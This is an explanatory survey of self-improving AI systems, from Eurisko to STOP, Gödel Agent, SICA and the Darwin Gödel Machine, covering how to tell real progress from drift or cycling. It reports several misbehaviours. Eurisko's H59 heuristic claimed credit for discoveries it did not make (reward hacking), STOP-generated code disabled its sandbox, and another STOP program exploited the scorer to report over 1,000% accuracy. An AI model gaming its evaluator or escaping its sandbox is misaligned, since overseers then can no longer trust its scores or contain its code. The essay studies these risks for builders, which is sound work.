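# Self-improving AI systems: how to tell accumulated progress from drift, stagnation and cycling

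## Self-improving systems and the ways they can succeed or fail

A self-improving AI system is a program that changes itself, tests the result and builds on the versions it keeps. Most current examples are agents, which combine a foundation model (a large pretrained model, such as a language model) with a harness, the code that gives the model tools, memory, prompts and a workflow. For example, an agent that repairs software bugs can edit its own harness, because the harness is also software. If the edited agent repairs more of a set of practice bugs than the old one did, it replaces the old one and becomes the starting point for the next edit.

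*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces the idea of self-improving machines from I. J. Good, who in the 1960s imagined an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines, to EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. EURISKO depended heavily on its user, who read its output and discarded the unproductive rules. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, relies on proof instead of a user's judgment, and rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will raise its expected reward. Present-day systems use test scores, a weaker check than proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps an archive of its own rewrites and checks them on coding benchmarks.

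Unlike a proof, a test score can't settle whether a change helps. It is only evidence, and sometimes poor evidence, so a system that tries hundreds of changes will accept some that do nothing and some that do harm. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers, 74% of them from 2026, and treats every such system as a bet that some automatic signal can replace a person's judgment. Whether the replacement works depends on the signal.

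### The loop

Nearly all of these systems repeat the same four steps. The system proposes a change, usually after a foundation model has read the records of earlier attempts and guessed what went wrong. It then implements the change as running code, a new prompt or new weights. An evaluator, which can be a benchmark, a proof checker, an opponent or another model, scores the new version. Finally, the system applies a rule to keep or discard that version, most simply by comparing its score with that of the best version so far.

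Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, write the last step as an equation. Let Aₜ be the agent after t rounds and Ãₜ₊₁ the proposed successor. If the rule accepts the successor, Aₜ₊₁ = Ãₜ₊₁; otherwise, Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ. The next proposal therefore starts from whatever the rule has accepted, including any mistakes.

Self-improving systems differ in which part they change, and the survey by Chen and colleagues has examples of each kind. Self-Refine improves only the output, by having a model draft an answer, criticise it and revise it. Reflexion changes the memory, storing written notes on failed attempts to consult on later ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its harness. STaR changes the weights by having the model write out many chains of reasoning and training it further on those that reached the correct answer. In R-Zero the tasks change as well, because one copy of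 a model sets problems at the edge of what another copy can solve. In Escher-Loop the improvement procedure can also change, because the agents that rewrite other agents rewrite themselves too.

Ren and colleagues usefully separate the work in this collection by whether a change persists into later tasks. If it does, in either the weights or the harness, it counts as self-modification. Working notes that are discarded when a task ends are part of doing the task, and a revised answer doesn't count either, however much better it is than the draft.

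### Better products, better systems, better improvers

People often confuse three claims that need different evidence. If an agent tries thirty patches for one bug and submits the best, the program improves, but the agent is no better at fixing the next bug. Zhou and colleagues place AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, in the same category because its search improves task programs, which by itself is only task solving.

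For the second claim, that the agent has improved, they set four conditions. The change must affect an identifiable part of the agent, it must come from the agent's own coding experience, the agent must actually use it in later work, and the later work must be better than the old agent would have managed under comparable conditions. They measure the last of these as an expected gain:

ΔJ = E[ s(Aₜ₊₁, q; B) − s(Aₜ, q; B) ]

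Here q is a task drawn from the kind of work the agent is supposed to do, s is the score, and B is a budget that both versions share. The shared budget matters because a new version that makes twice as many attempts per task will often score higher, and the old version could have made the same gain with a larger budget.

A third, stronger claim is that a system has made a recursive gain, which is an improvement in its ability to make further improvements, as distinct from its ability to do tasks. An agent that goes from repairing 40% of bugs to repairing 60% may be no better at choosing edits to its own harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a second survey with the same title, states that repeated optimization does not establish recursive improvement. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) notes that scores can also keep rising because of accumulated experience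 or extra computing power. The natural check is to give the old improver and the new one the same starting system and the same budget, and see which produces the better successor.

The second claim can be true even when the third is false. Chen and colleagues describe industrial training pipelines that preserve what a model has learned from one campaign to the next but build up no knowledge of how to run the next campaign. They call this "scientific amnesia". Wu and colleagues look at recursive gains and find that some systems have improved how they produce updates in limited settings, but they find no unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement in the studies they review.

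### Why novelty is not enough

Judging a self-improving system takes more than checking whether it keeps producing new things. Researchers who study artificial life and evolution call systems that do this without a fixed end point open-ended. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the term a formal definition, under which novelty alone is not enough.

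Their definition starts with an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts (designs, programs, strategies) and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some T′ beyond T with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

So if the observer stops learning at any point, something less predictable is always still to come. The system is learnable if, for every t < t′ < T,

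E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

which means that a longer history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. An open-ended system, for that observer, is one with both properties.

Television static shows why novelty and learnability are both needed. Once an observer has learned the statistics of static, there is nothing further to learn, so it stops being novel. If someone instead keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, each switch may be a surprise, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so learnability fails. An agent that replaced its harness every night with an unrelated program would fail in the same way, because each new program would be surprising but wouldn't build on the previous one.

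Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. A human expert would find novelty in a Go program's training, but an oracle that already knew perfect Go would not. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, an agent that trains on an enormous range of generated 3D tasks, stays open-ended for about a month before novelty levels off. A system can also meet the definition and still have gaps in what it has learned. For example, researchers found strategies that beat superhuman Go programs and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

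Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that even both properties together don't guarantee progress, because an agent can keep producing novel and learnable strategies without acquiring any information that helps it perform better. They would tie the definition to reward instead. For each level of expected reward, they ask how much an agent must know about its environment to reach it, and they call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that amount growing in proportion to time. This definition is closer to what a builder wants, but so far they have worked it out only for bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown payoffs. For a system that rewrites its own harness, it is safer to ask separately whether it keeps producing new things and whether it is getting better.

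### Ten versions of one agent

To illustrate the possible outcomes, suppose a bug-repairing agent edits its own harness nine times, producing ten versions. The loop keeps a new version if it beats the last one kept on a selection test of 100 practice bugs. Each version gets one attempt at each bug, so luck can move the score by a few points. An outsider also runs every version on a held-out test of 1,000 other bugs, with several attempts at each, which is accurate to about a point. The held-out results are not used in any decision.

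| Version | What the harness does differently | Selection test (%) | Decision | Held-out test (%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 40 | – | 40 | – |
| 2 | Runs the project's tests before submitting | 47 | Keep | 46 | Accumulation |
| 3 | Uses the output of those tests to find the faulty file | 53 | Keep | 52 | Accumulation |
| 4 | Rewords its instructions | 55 | Keep | 52 | Drift |
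| 5 | Rewords them again | 57 | Keep | 51 | Drift |
| 6 | Adds a second search tool | 54 | Discard | 51 | Stagnation |
| 7 | Stores longer notes | 56 | Discard | 50 | Stagnation |
| 8 | Rewrites whole files instead of making small edits | 58 | Keep | 48 | Cycling |
| 9 | Goes back to small edits | 59 | Keep | 51 | Cycling |
| 10 | Goes back to whole files | 61 | Keep | 48 | Cycling |

In this run, seven of nine proposals were accepted and the agent's score on the selection test rose from 40 to 61. However, its score on the held-out test peaked at version 3 and ended four points lower, so the operator would have done better to save money by stopping at version 3.

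Accumulation means that the system keeps its gains, that they hold on held-out tests, and that later gains build on them. Versions 2 and 3 meet all three conditions, including the last, because version 3 depends on reading the output of a test run that version 2 introduced. In a real run, AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent, accepted seven of 99 proposals over eight days, and the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. This looks like accumulation on the grade that the loop used to choose its versions. Because of that selection, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the paper on AIDE², does not offer the rise as evidence of wider gains and tests for those on other benchmarks.

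Drift is change from version to version with no real gain, because the filter accepts changes that are not improvements. Luck alone can cause it. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) rescored every version from sixteen runs of two methods that evolve an agent's prompts and skills, using eight attempts per task instead of the loop's one. Gains had grown to between 6.9 and 9.0 percentage points when measured inside the loop, but were between −3.2 and +0.4 when rescored. The finding may not carry over to systems that evolve programs using a deterministic score, where other researchers report steady gains. Zeng and colleagues leave that question open.

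An evaluator that cannot measure the goal also produces drift. In a small pilot, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent redesigned a website for simulated visitors and judged its own changes. In one run it recorded six improvements in a row, but conversions, the number of visitors who took the action the site was meant to encourage, rose from 33 to 47, 95 and 104 and then fell to 98, 97 and 91.

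Drift can occur even when luck plays no part in the scores and the system does not overrate its own work. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that when a benchmark has a time limit, each accepted step can raise the measured score while the true score falls. Suppose an agent solves six tasks within the limit and would solve three more with a little extra time. If its successor solves seven within the limit and can't solve the rest in any amount of time, the measured score rises from six to seven, while the true score, which counts tasks solved with or without extra time, falls from nine to seven.

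In stagnation, the system still proposes changes, but none is a further improvement. Versions 6 and 7 are examples, and the filter correctly rejected them. If version 6 had scored 56 on the held-out test, the loop would have been rejecting a real improvement, which is a different fault with a different remedy. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) found both accumulation and something like stagnation under one protocol. On held-out games of chess, Go and Hex, some frontier agents made large, sustained gains, while others stayed near where they began. A stagnating system can also look busy. Chen and colleagues report an experiment in which models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, and what remained was mostly rewording. One verification step in the third round was enough to restart progress.

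A system is cycling when it returns to earlier behaviour or strategies while each step looks like an improvement on the last. Version 9 works the way version 5 did and version 10 the way version 8 did, yet each beat its predecessor on the selection test. Telling this apart from drift would require knowing what each version does, as well as the two columns of scores. In this example, the apparent improvements come from luck on the test. When versions compete against each other, each can really beat the last and the system can still cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

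A real run can show several of the patterns in the table at once, so anyone who builds or judges such a system needs to know which observations would show that the run accumulated progress. Held-out scores for every version are a start, along with a record of what each version changed and which version it came from. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) adds that a rise across checkpoints does not by itself prove self-evolution, and it uses paired comparisons on the same held-out episodes to separate the effect of the evolution procedure from the effect of the material the agent has stored. Even in the good stretch of the invented run, some of the climb from 40 to 46 may come only from extra computing time on each bug, because version 2 runs the project's tests and version 1 does not.

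## Deciding what the system may change about itself

All nine edits in that invented run produced a working agent, though not always a better one. In a real program, deleting a random line of working code or swapping two lines usually causes a crash, so a system that edits itself needs a source of changes that have a decent chance of running. It also needs limits on what it can edit, because otherwise it could change the code that scores it.

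Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, ran into both problems with Eurisko, a program he began in 1976. *EURISKO*, his 1983 report, describes a simulation of animals that competed and bred. The animals hardly evolved when mutations were random, but they evolved quickly once Eurisko guided the mutations with rules drawn from earlier generations. One such rule was that successful changes to one trait usually came with a change to some other trait. A single generation could then produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears.

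Lenat likewise found that random changes to a large program mostly produced errors. Eurisko had some success at rewriting functions, but only those he had already split into small parts, each with a label that fixed what it was for and roughly what it should look like.

### From AM to Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, Lenat's doctoral project. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), an article that draws on interviews with Lenat, reports that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as trying a more general version of any concept that has few examples. AM used these rules to combine and alter concepts, and got from sets to whole numbers, then to arithmetic and prime numbers, and then to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

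After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce fewer good concepts. Their share of its new concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it defined things that don't exist, such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat thought this happened because he had written the heuristics for sets, and they were little help in number theory. AM could not write new heuristics, so the obvious remedy was to make the heuristics editable and let them work on each other.

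That was much harder than he expected. AM and Eurisko were both written in the programming language Lisp, and each heuristic was at first two large blocks of code, one for when to act and one for what to do. Some blocks were longer than a page, and changing them almost always produced rubbish. Over about six years, Lenat divided the blocks among dozens of small "slots", each with a narrow purpose, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. The same editing operations then began to produce useful rules.

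In one of his examples, a heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so another heuristic, for generalizing whatever succeeds often, led Eurisko to try revising it. H12's test for whether it might be relevant joined several conditions with AND, and Eurisko made a copy that joined them with OR. The copy passed the test far more often but was relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in such tests. Most of these were probably too general, so Eurisko gave each one only a limited chance of taking effect and recorded how well it worked. The heuristic about AND and OR became permanent.

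Every entry in Eurisko, including its heuristics, had a Worth score between 0 and 1,000 that rose and fell with experience. In a war game, for instance, the energy gun's Worth fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that cheap armour could stop it. A separate score recorded how useful the entry had been to Eurisko itself, including how much computing time it had wasted and whether changes to it had led anywhere. The energy gun's second score fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time looking for analogies between it and other weapons and got nothing from them.

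In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200 as interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics and seven were new kinds of slot. Lenat was disappointed that Eurisko found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. It did better in areas that people had explored less, such as three-dimensional chip design and the war game.

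### The fleet, the cheat and the stories about them

Lenat applied Eurisko to Traveller's Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. He typed in 146 concepts that covered the rules, plus a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old version and the new, and looked for general rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked those rules against earlier battles and used the ones that held up to guide the next alterations. Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved, but at a lower worth, and tried a very different design.

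After about 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle the fleet lost about 50 ships while sinking all 20 of the enemy's. Lenat won the 1981 national tournament with this fleet, though he had never played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982 with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships.

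Lenat helped Eurisko win by weeding its heuristics after every 12 hours or so of running and rewarding the ones he liked. He credited 60% of the win to himself and 40% to the program. He also acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game that had little bearing on real naval design. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

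H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, reached a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum, but Lenat could not see what was so good about it. He traced its behaviour and found that whenever a new conjecture with high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The heuristics could rewrite any safeguard in the ordinary code, so Lenat added a small layer of protected code that the rest of Eurisko could not modify.

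All of this is in Lenat's own paper, written soon after the events, and a Traveller magazine printed the design of the 1981 fleet. Other parts of the legend have weaker support. The story that the organisers threatened to end the tournament if Eurisko won a third time comes from Lenat's 1984 recollection, which Johnson quotes. In his paper, Lenat was looking forward to the 1983 contest. In later retellings, the 1982 fleet wins by blowing up its own crippled ships, but that detail is not in the paper.

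The best-known anecdote about Eurisko was embellished in retelling. Lenat reports that during an ill-advised experiment, Eurisko produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible, and that this heuristic was one of the first it deleted. In the version in *The Expert Systems Phenomenon* (Forsyth, 1984), Eurisko wrote the rule after noticing that human rules tended to be better than its own, and the rule was the very first it deleted. The core of the story matches, but Lenat's account doesn't include that motive or say that the rule was the very first deleted.

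### Why they worked, and why they stopped

In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why AM and Eurisko appeared to work. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short Lisp program. Lisp has deep roots in mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp program often gives another sensible mathematical concept. For example, AM defined a set of sets in a few lines that checked whether something was a set and whether each of its members was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives another meaningful definition. They argued that AM was actually searching among short Lisp programs, where useful ones were common. As its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same small changes stopped producing anything of value. Heuristics had no such natural fit with Lisp, so Lenat had to engineer one with slots.

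Kenneth Haase, who rebuilt Eurisko at MIT under the name Cyrano, thought this was correct but incomplete. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) argues that AM's success and later failure depended at least as much on how it turned discoveries into material for further discoveries. A follow-up, also titled *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), gives an example. AM arrived at numbers through an operation called CANONIZE, which replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, so that any two lists of equal length became identical. But CANONIZE could recognise only a few simple patterns in the structure of lists, and the numbers it produced had no such structure left. It could therefore do nothing with its own output, and AM used it only once. A system can accumulate gains only if its editing procedure works on what it has already made.

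Neither explanation had been tested much. Dietterich (1987), in a mailing-list post titled *Lenat's AM program*, counted three successive explanations from Lenat, who first credited the heuristics, then the representation, and in 1987 blamed the program's final failure on a lack of general knowledge about the world. Dietterich suspected that AM's operations for making concepts simply generated a space full of interesting ones, and that a brute-force search would therefore have done nearly as well. He cited a result from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, whose operators had rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by brute force without changing the code inside any concept. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) had already complained in the paper *AM* that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance.

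Lenat and Dietterich both think AM did well because good concepts lay close to the ones it already had, but they disagree about whether Lisp was the reason. For someone building a system today, their shared explanation is enough to suggest measuring how many proposed changes are useful and whether that number falls as the system grows.

### When a language model writes the changes

Foundation models have made workable changes much easier to find. Ren and colleagues contrast older systems, which had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, with current ones, in which a model can reason about a change in ordinary language before making it. A model trained on a great deal of code can suggest running the tests before submitting a patch, a change that random edits would almost never produce. Three systems from 2023 to 2025 show how builders used this ability. All three ran on models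 now well behind the frontier, so their scores are of historical interest.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, in 2023. It edits an "improver", a short program that takes some other program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is itself a program, so it can take its own code as input. To score an improver, STOP checks how good the programs are that it produces. If I is the improver, L the language model, and each task consists of a starting program s and a scoring function u, then

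û(I) = average over tasks of u( I(u, s, L) )

and each round computes

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁( û, Iₜ₋₁, L ).

The current improver tries to write a better improver. With GPT-4, the average score on a puzzle about finding a hidden pattern in noisy data rose over successive rounds. The strategies GPT-4 wrote into the improver included genetic algorithms, beam search (which keeps several promising candidates at once) and simulated annealing (which accepts some worse candidates early on to avoid getting stuck). An improver developed on that puzzle also helped on tasks it had not seen. On 3SAT, a logic problem, the starting improver reached about 21% and the evolved one about 75%. On a quadratic assignment problem, the gain was under two points.

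With the weaker GPT-3.5, the same loop made the improver worse from round to round. A likely reason is that the starting improver compares new candidates only with each other, not with the version they came from, so if all of them are worse, it passes on the least bad one. This seldom happens with a strong model but may happen often with a weak one, and each poor improver then has to write the next. Keeping the current improver unless a candidate scores higher would remove much of this risk, though a noisy score could still let bad versions through.

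Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues released in 2024, can change more of itself. While it runs, it can read its own code in memory and replace any function there, including the ones that decide how to make the next change. It repeatedly inspects its code, edits it, tests the result on sample problems and reads the feedback. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, it started from a simple step-by-step prompt that scored 28% and built an agent that scored 64%, with GPT-3.5 answering the questions in both cases. When it was not restricted to GPT-3.5, it reached about 91%, but largely by handing questions to the stronger GPT-4o. Switching models is a sensible way to raise the score, but the resulting gain is almost no evidence that the agent's design had improved.

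The freedom also had drawbacks. The agent's performance dropped at some point in 92 of 100 runs on MGSM, although it usually recovered. In 14 runs the agent finished worse than it started, and in four it broke itself and stopped.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues (2025), is closer to the systems in use now. It edits its whole harness, but only between test runs, and it keeps every version. In each round, the best version so far reads earlier results, chooses an improvement and writes it into a copy of the code. A fixed procedure then scores the copy, with half the weight on task success and a quarter each on cost and speed. Over 15 rounds, SICA built better tools for editing files and navigating code, and its score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 17% to 53%. The run cost about $7,000. The loop used the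 same sample to choose versions, so some of the gain may be luck or overfitting, though probably not most of it, given its size. The new harness barely helped on mathematics and science questions, where the underlying model was already strong.

### Where to draw the line

The table compares these three systems with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with Hyperagents, a 2026 successor that can also modify the code that makes the modifications. "Search policy" means how the agent looks for a solution to a task, and "parent selection" means the rule for choosing which stored version to modify next.

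| System | What it may edit | Improving procedure | Parent selection | Evaluator | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Prompts, search policy | Editable | Fixed: always the latest version | Fixed | Fixed |
| Gödel Agent | Tools, prompts, memory, search policy | Editable | No archive: continues from its current code | Fixed | Fixed weights, but one variant could call a stronger model |
| SICA | Tools, prompts, memory, search policy | Partly editable: the agent writes the edits, inside a fixed loop | Fixed: best version so far | Fixed | Fixed |
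| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools, prompts, memory, search policy | Partly editable, as in SICA | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hyperagents | Tools, prompts, memory, search policy | Editable | Fixed in the main experiments | Fixed | Fixed |

AM is the best argument for letting a system change a large part of itself. It could not change its heuristics, and it stalled when they no longer suited the new concepts it had developed. STOP tried genetic algorithms, which it could not have done if it had been free to change only the wording of a prompt. Keeping a part fixed assumes that it will still be good enough after everything around it has improved, and that assumption looks weak for a procedure someone wrote quickly.

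But a deeper edit can also do more damage. Lenat stored Eurisko's control code in a form that the program could rewrite, and every attempt to rewrite it introduced bugs. Zhou and colleagues observe that as edits move from stored notes and tools to the agent's architecture and then to the model's weights, each change can affect more decisions and becomes harder to trace or undo. They find that commercial products mostly limit changes to notes and skills that people can inspect and harnesses that they can edit. That seems right for a product with paying users. It makes sense to allow much deeper edits in a research system that keeps old versions and runs new ones in isolation, because a broken edit there results in only one failed test.

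The loop has no way to recover from a bad change to the evaluator. It discards an edit that ruins the agent's search tool because the score drops, but it keeps an edit that makes the scoring more generous because the score rises. H59 did this on a small scale by corrupting the records that Eurisko used to assign credit. The same reasoning applies to whatever else the score depends on, including the limits on time and money and the list of models the agent may call, as Gödel Agent's jump to 91% shows. It also applies to the sandbox, the sealed environment in which new code runs. The code that GPT-4 wrote for STOP turned the sandbox off in under 1% of cases.

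A protected evaluator can still be flawed. Eurisko's crews of 101 exploited the game's rules without changing them. One program that STOP generated got an accuracy of more than 1,000% by returning its answers in a format that the unaltered scoring function mishandled. A fixed test can also become too easy for the system it tests. So someone will have to repair or replace the evaluator from time to time, and some recent systems have evaluators that change during the run. An evaluator can change and still be protected, as long as the version under test cannot change how it is scored.

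## Keeping earlier versions and choosing which to build on

A system that keeps its earlier versions has to choose which one to modify next. The obvious choice is the best version so far, which is the one SICA uses. This often works, but it fails when the system has to produce a worse version before it can reach a much better one. Suppose a bug-repairing agent can change a file only by rewriting all of it, and one edit gives it a tool that changes single lines. The agent may do worse at first, because its instructions still describe the old tool. A second edit that corrected the instructions would raise its score well above the original, but a loop that builds only on the best version will never make it.

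The version with the new tool and the old instructions is a stepping stone, a version of modest value from which a much better one can descend. To use stepping stones, a system needs an archive of earlier versions and a rule for parent selection that sometimes picks a version other than the best. Researchers in evolutionary computation, who breed programs and designs by repeated variation and selection, were working on such rules long before language models could write code.

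### When the score points the wrong way

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if following the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull. To get free, you have to push your fingers further in, which looks like getting more stuck. Their answer is novelty search, which ignores the score and rewards each new candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones.

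The experimenter first has to describe behaviour in numbers. For robots in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the position where each robot ended up. The novelty of a robot x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest robot in behaviour among the current population and an archive of robots that were unusually novel when they first appeared. The most novel robots become the parents of the next generation, and any robot whose ρ exceeds a threshold enters the archive. Because the archive records where the search has been, a robot that returns there gets a low novelty score. The search uses the goal only to decide when to stop.

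In the experiment, a small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary method called NEAT altered the networks and gradually enlarged them. Some runs rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, and others rewarded novelty. The harder of two mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal to get through. Rewarding novelty solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness solved it in only 3, which was no better than choosing parents at random, which solved it in 4. Both rewards always solved the easier maze, but rewarding novelty took about a third as many evaluations.

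Lehman and Stanley also found that novelty search usually failed when they removed two of the maze's outer walls, which let robots wander off into empty space and earn novelty for every new spot they reached. It solved the open maze in only 5 of 100 runs, though rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, with 2. An agent that edits its own code is more like the open maze, because a program can be different and useless in endless ways.

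Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune's MAP-Elites algorithm, introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), keeps the variety but brings back the score. The user picks a few features that describe a solution and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell stores the best solution found so far with feature values in that cell's range, called its elite. The algorithm repeatedly picks a filled cell, makes an altered copy of its elite, scores the copy and measures its features. It then stores the copy in the cell that matches those features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution.

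For a bug-repairing agent, the features might be the cost per bug and the number of attempts. A cheap agent that repairs 40% of bugs would then not compete with an expensive one that repairs 55%, and a good way of saving money would be kept until another version could use it. However, filling a grid takes many evaluations. Mouret set out to reduce that number in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018). Running many evaluations is practical when each is a short simulation, but testing a single coding agent can cost hundreds of dollars, so the systems described below keep archives without trying to fill a grid.

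### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea of an archive to agents that rewrite their own harness. They started with one simple agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One tool ran shell commands, and the other could view or overwrite whole files but not parts of them. Each round of the loop has five steps:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for some versions than others.
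2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It then describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent makes this improvement in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on coding tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score, however low that is.

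In the second step, o1's input also includes the hidden tests for the failed task, so its proposals could leak the answers. Zhang and colleagues prompted o1 to propose only improvements that would help with any project, and they found no memorised solutions when they read the logs and code changes.

Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so the system tests in stages. Every child first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200. Weaker versions therefore have less reliable scores. The first 60 tasks also come from only two Python projects, Django and Sphinx.

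The odds of becoming a parent depend on an agent's score and on how many working children it already has. If agent i has solved a fraction αᵢ of its tasks and has nᵢ children that can edit code, then

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5)))

hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

pᵢ = sᵢhᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼhⱼ

where pᵢ is the chance that a given draw picks agent i. The term s rises with the score, and h falls as the agent has more children. Agents with perfect scores are not eligible. Here is the calculation for three invented agents:

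| Agent | Score α | Working children n | s | h | s × h | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 25.5% |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 1.00 | 0.269 | 68.5% |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.50 | 0.024 | 6.0% |

A has the best score, but B is more than twice as likely to be the next parent because it has no children yet. If B later has four working children, the chances become 56% for A, 30% for B and 13% for C. C's chance never drops to zero, so the system can still return to a poor version many rounds later.

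Over 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run used Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, with o3-mini attempting the tasks. The score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The winner had scored higher, 38.0%, on the 50 exercises used in the search, and some of that difference is probably luck in the selection. The winning agents could view a file by line and replace a single piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them. The SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

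Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants later beat every earlier version. This is the experiment's most direct evidence of stepping stones, because a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded both agents. It doesn't prove that the lower-scoring agents were necessary, since such a loop might have found another route, and an agent can also score below its parent by chance.

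### How far the gains carried over

Zhang and colleagues tested the finished agents with different foundation models, without evolving the agents further. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% with the original harness and 59.5% with the evolved one. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The harness evolved on Polyglot helped other models much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, each a gain of about three exercises out of 225. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence of transfer too, but the gains seem too small to be strong evidence. Perhaps the changes evolved on Polyglot mostly made up for weaknesses that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not.

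Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot. But the Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. SWE-bench tasks often require changes to several files, while a Polyglot exercise mostly involves one, so habits learned on SWE-bench could plausibly help on both. An agent that Zhang and colleagues evolved only on Python exercises did nearly as well in the other languages as one evolved on all the languages, and far better than the starting agent.

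These results make it unlikely that the SWE-bench agent had only adapted to its test. They don't show whether the archive caused the improvement, since a simpler search might have found the same editing tool.

### Did the archive cause the gain?

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran three variants:

| Variant | Version it modifies | What makes the change | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
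|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Weighted draw from the archive | The chosen version | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive | The newest working version | The chosen version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy | The best version so far | The chosen version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed improver | Weighted draw from the archive | The original agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The paper's main text bases its case for the archive on a comparison with a variant that has none, which scored 27 points lower on SWE-bench and 24 points lower on Polyglot. The comparison is weak because the variant replaces its current version with any child that still runs, even a much worse one, and then has to build on that child. A fairer baseline would also store only one version, but keep the best one found so far.

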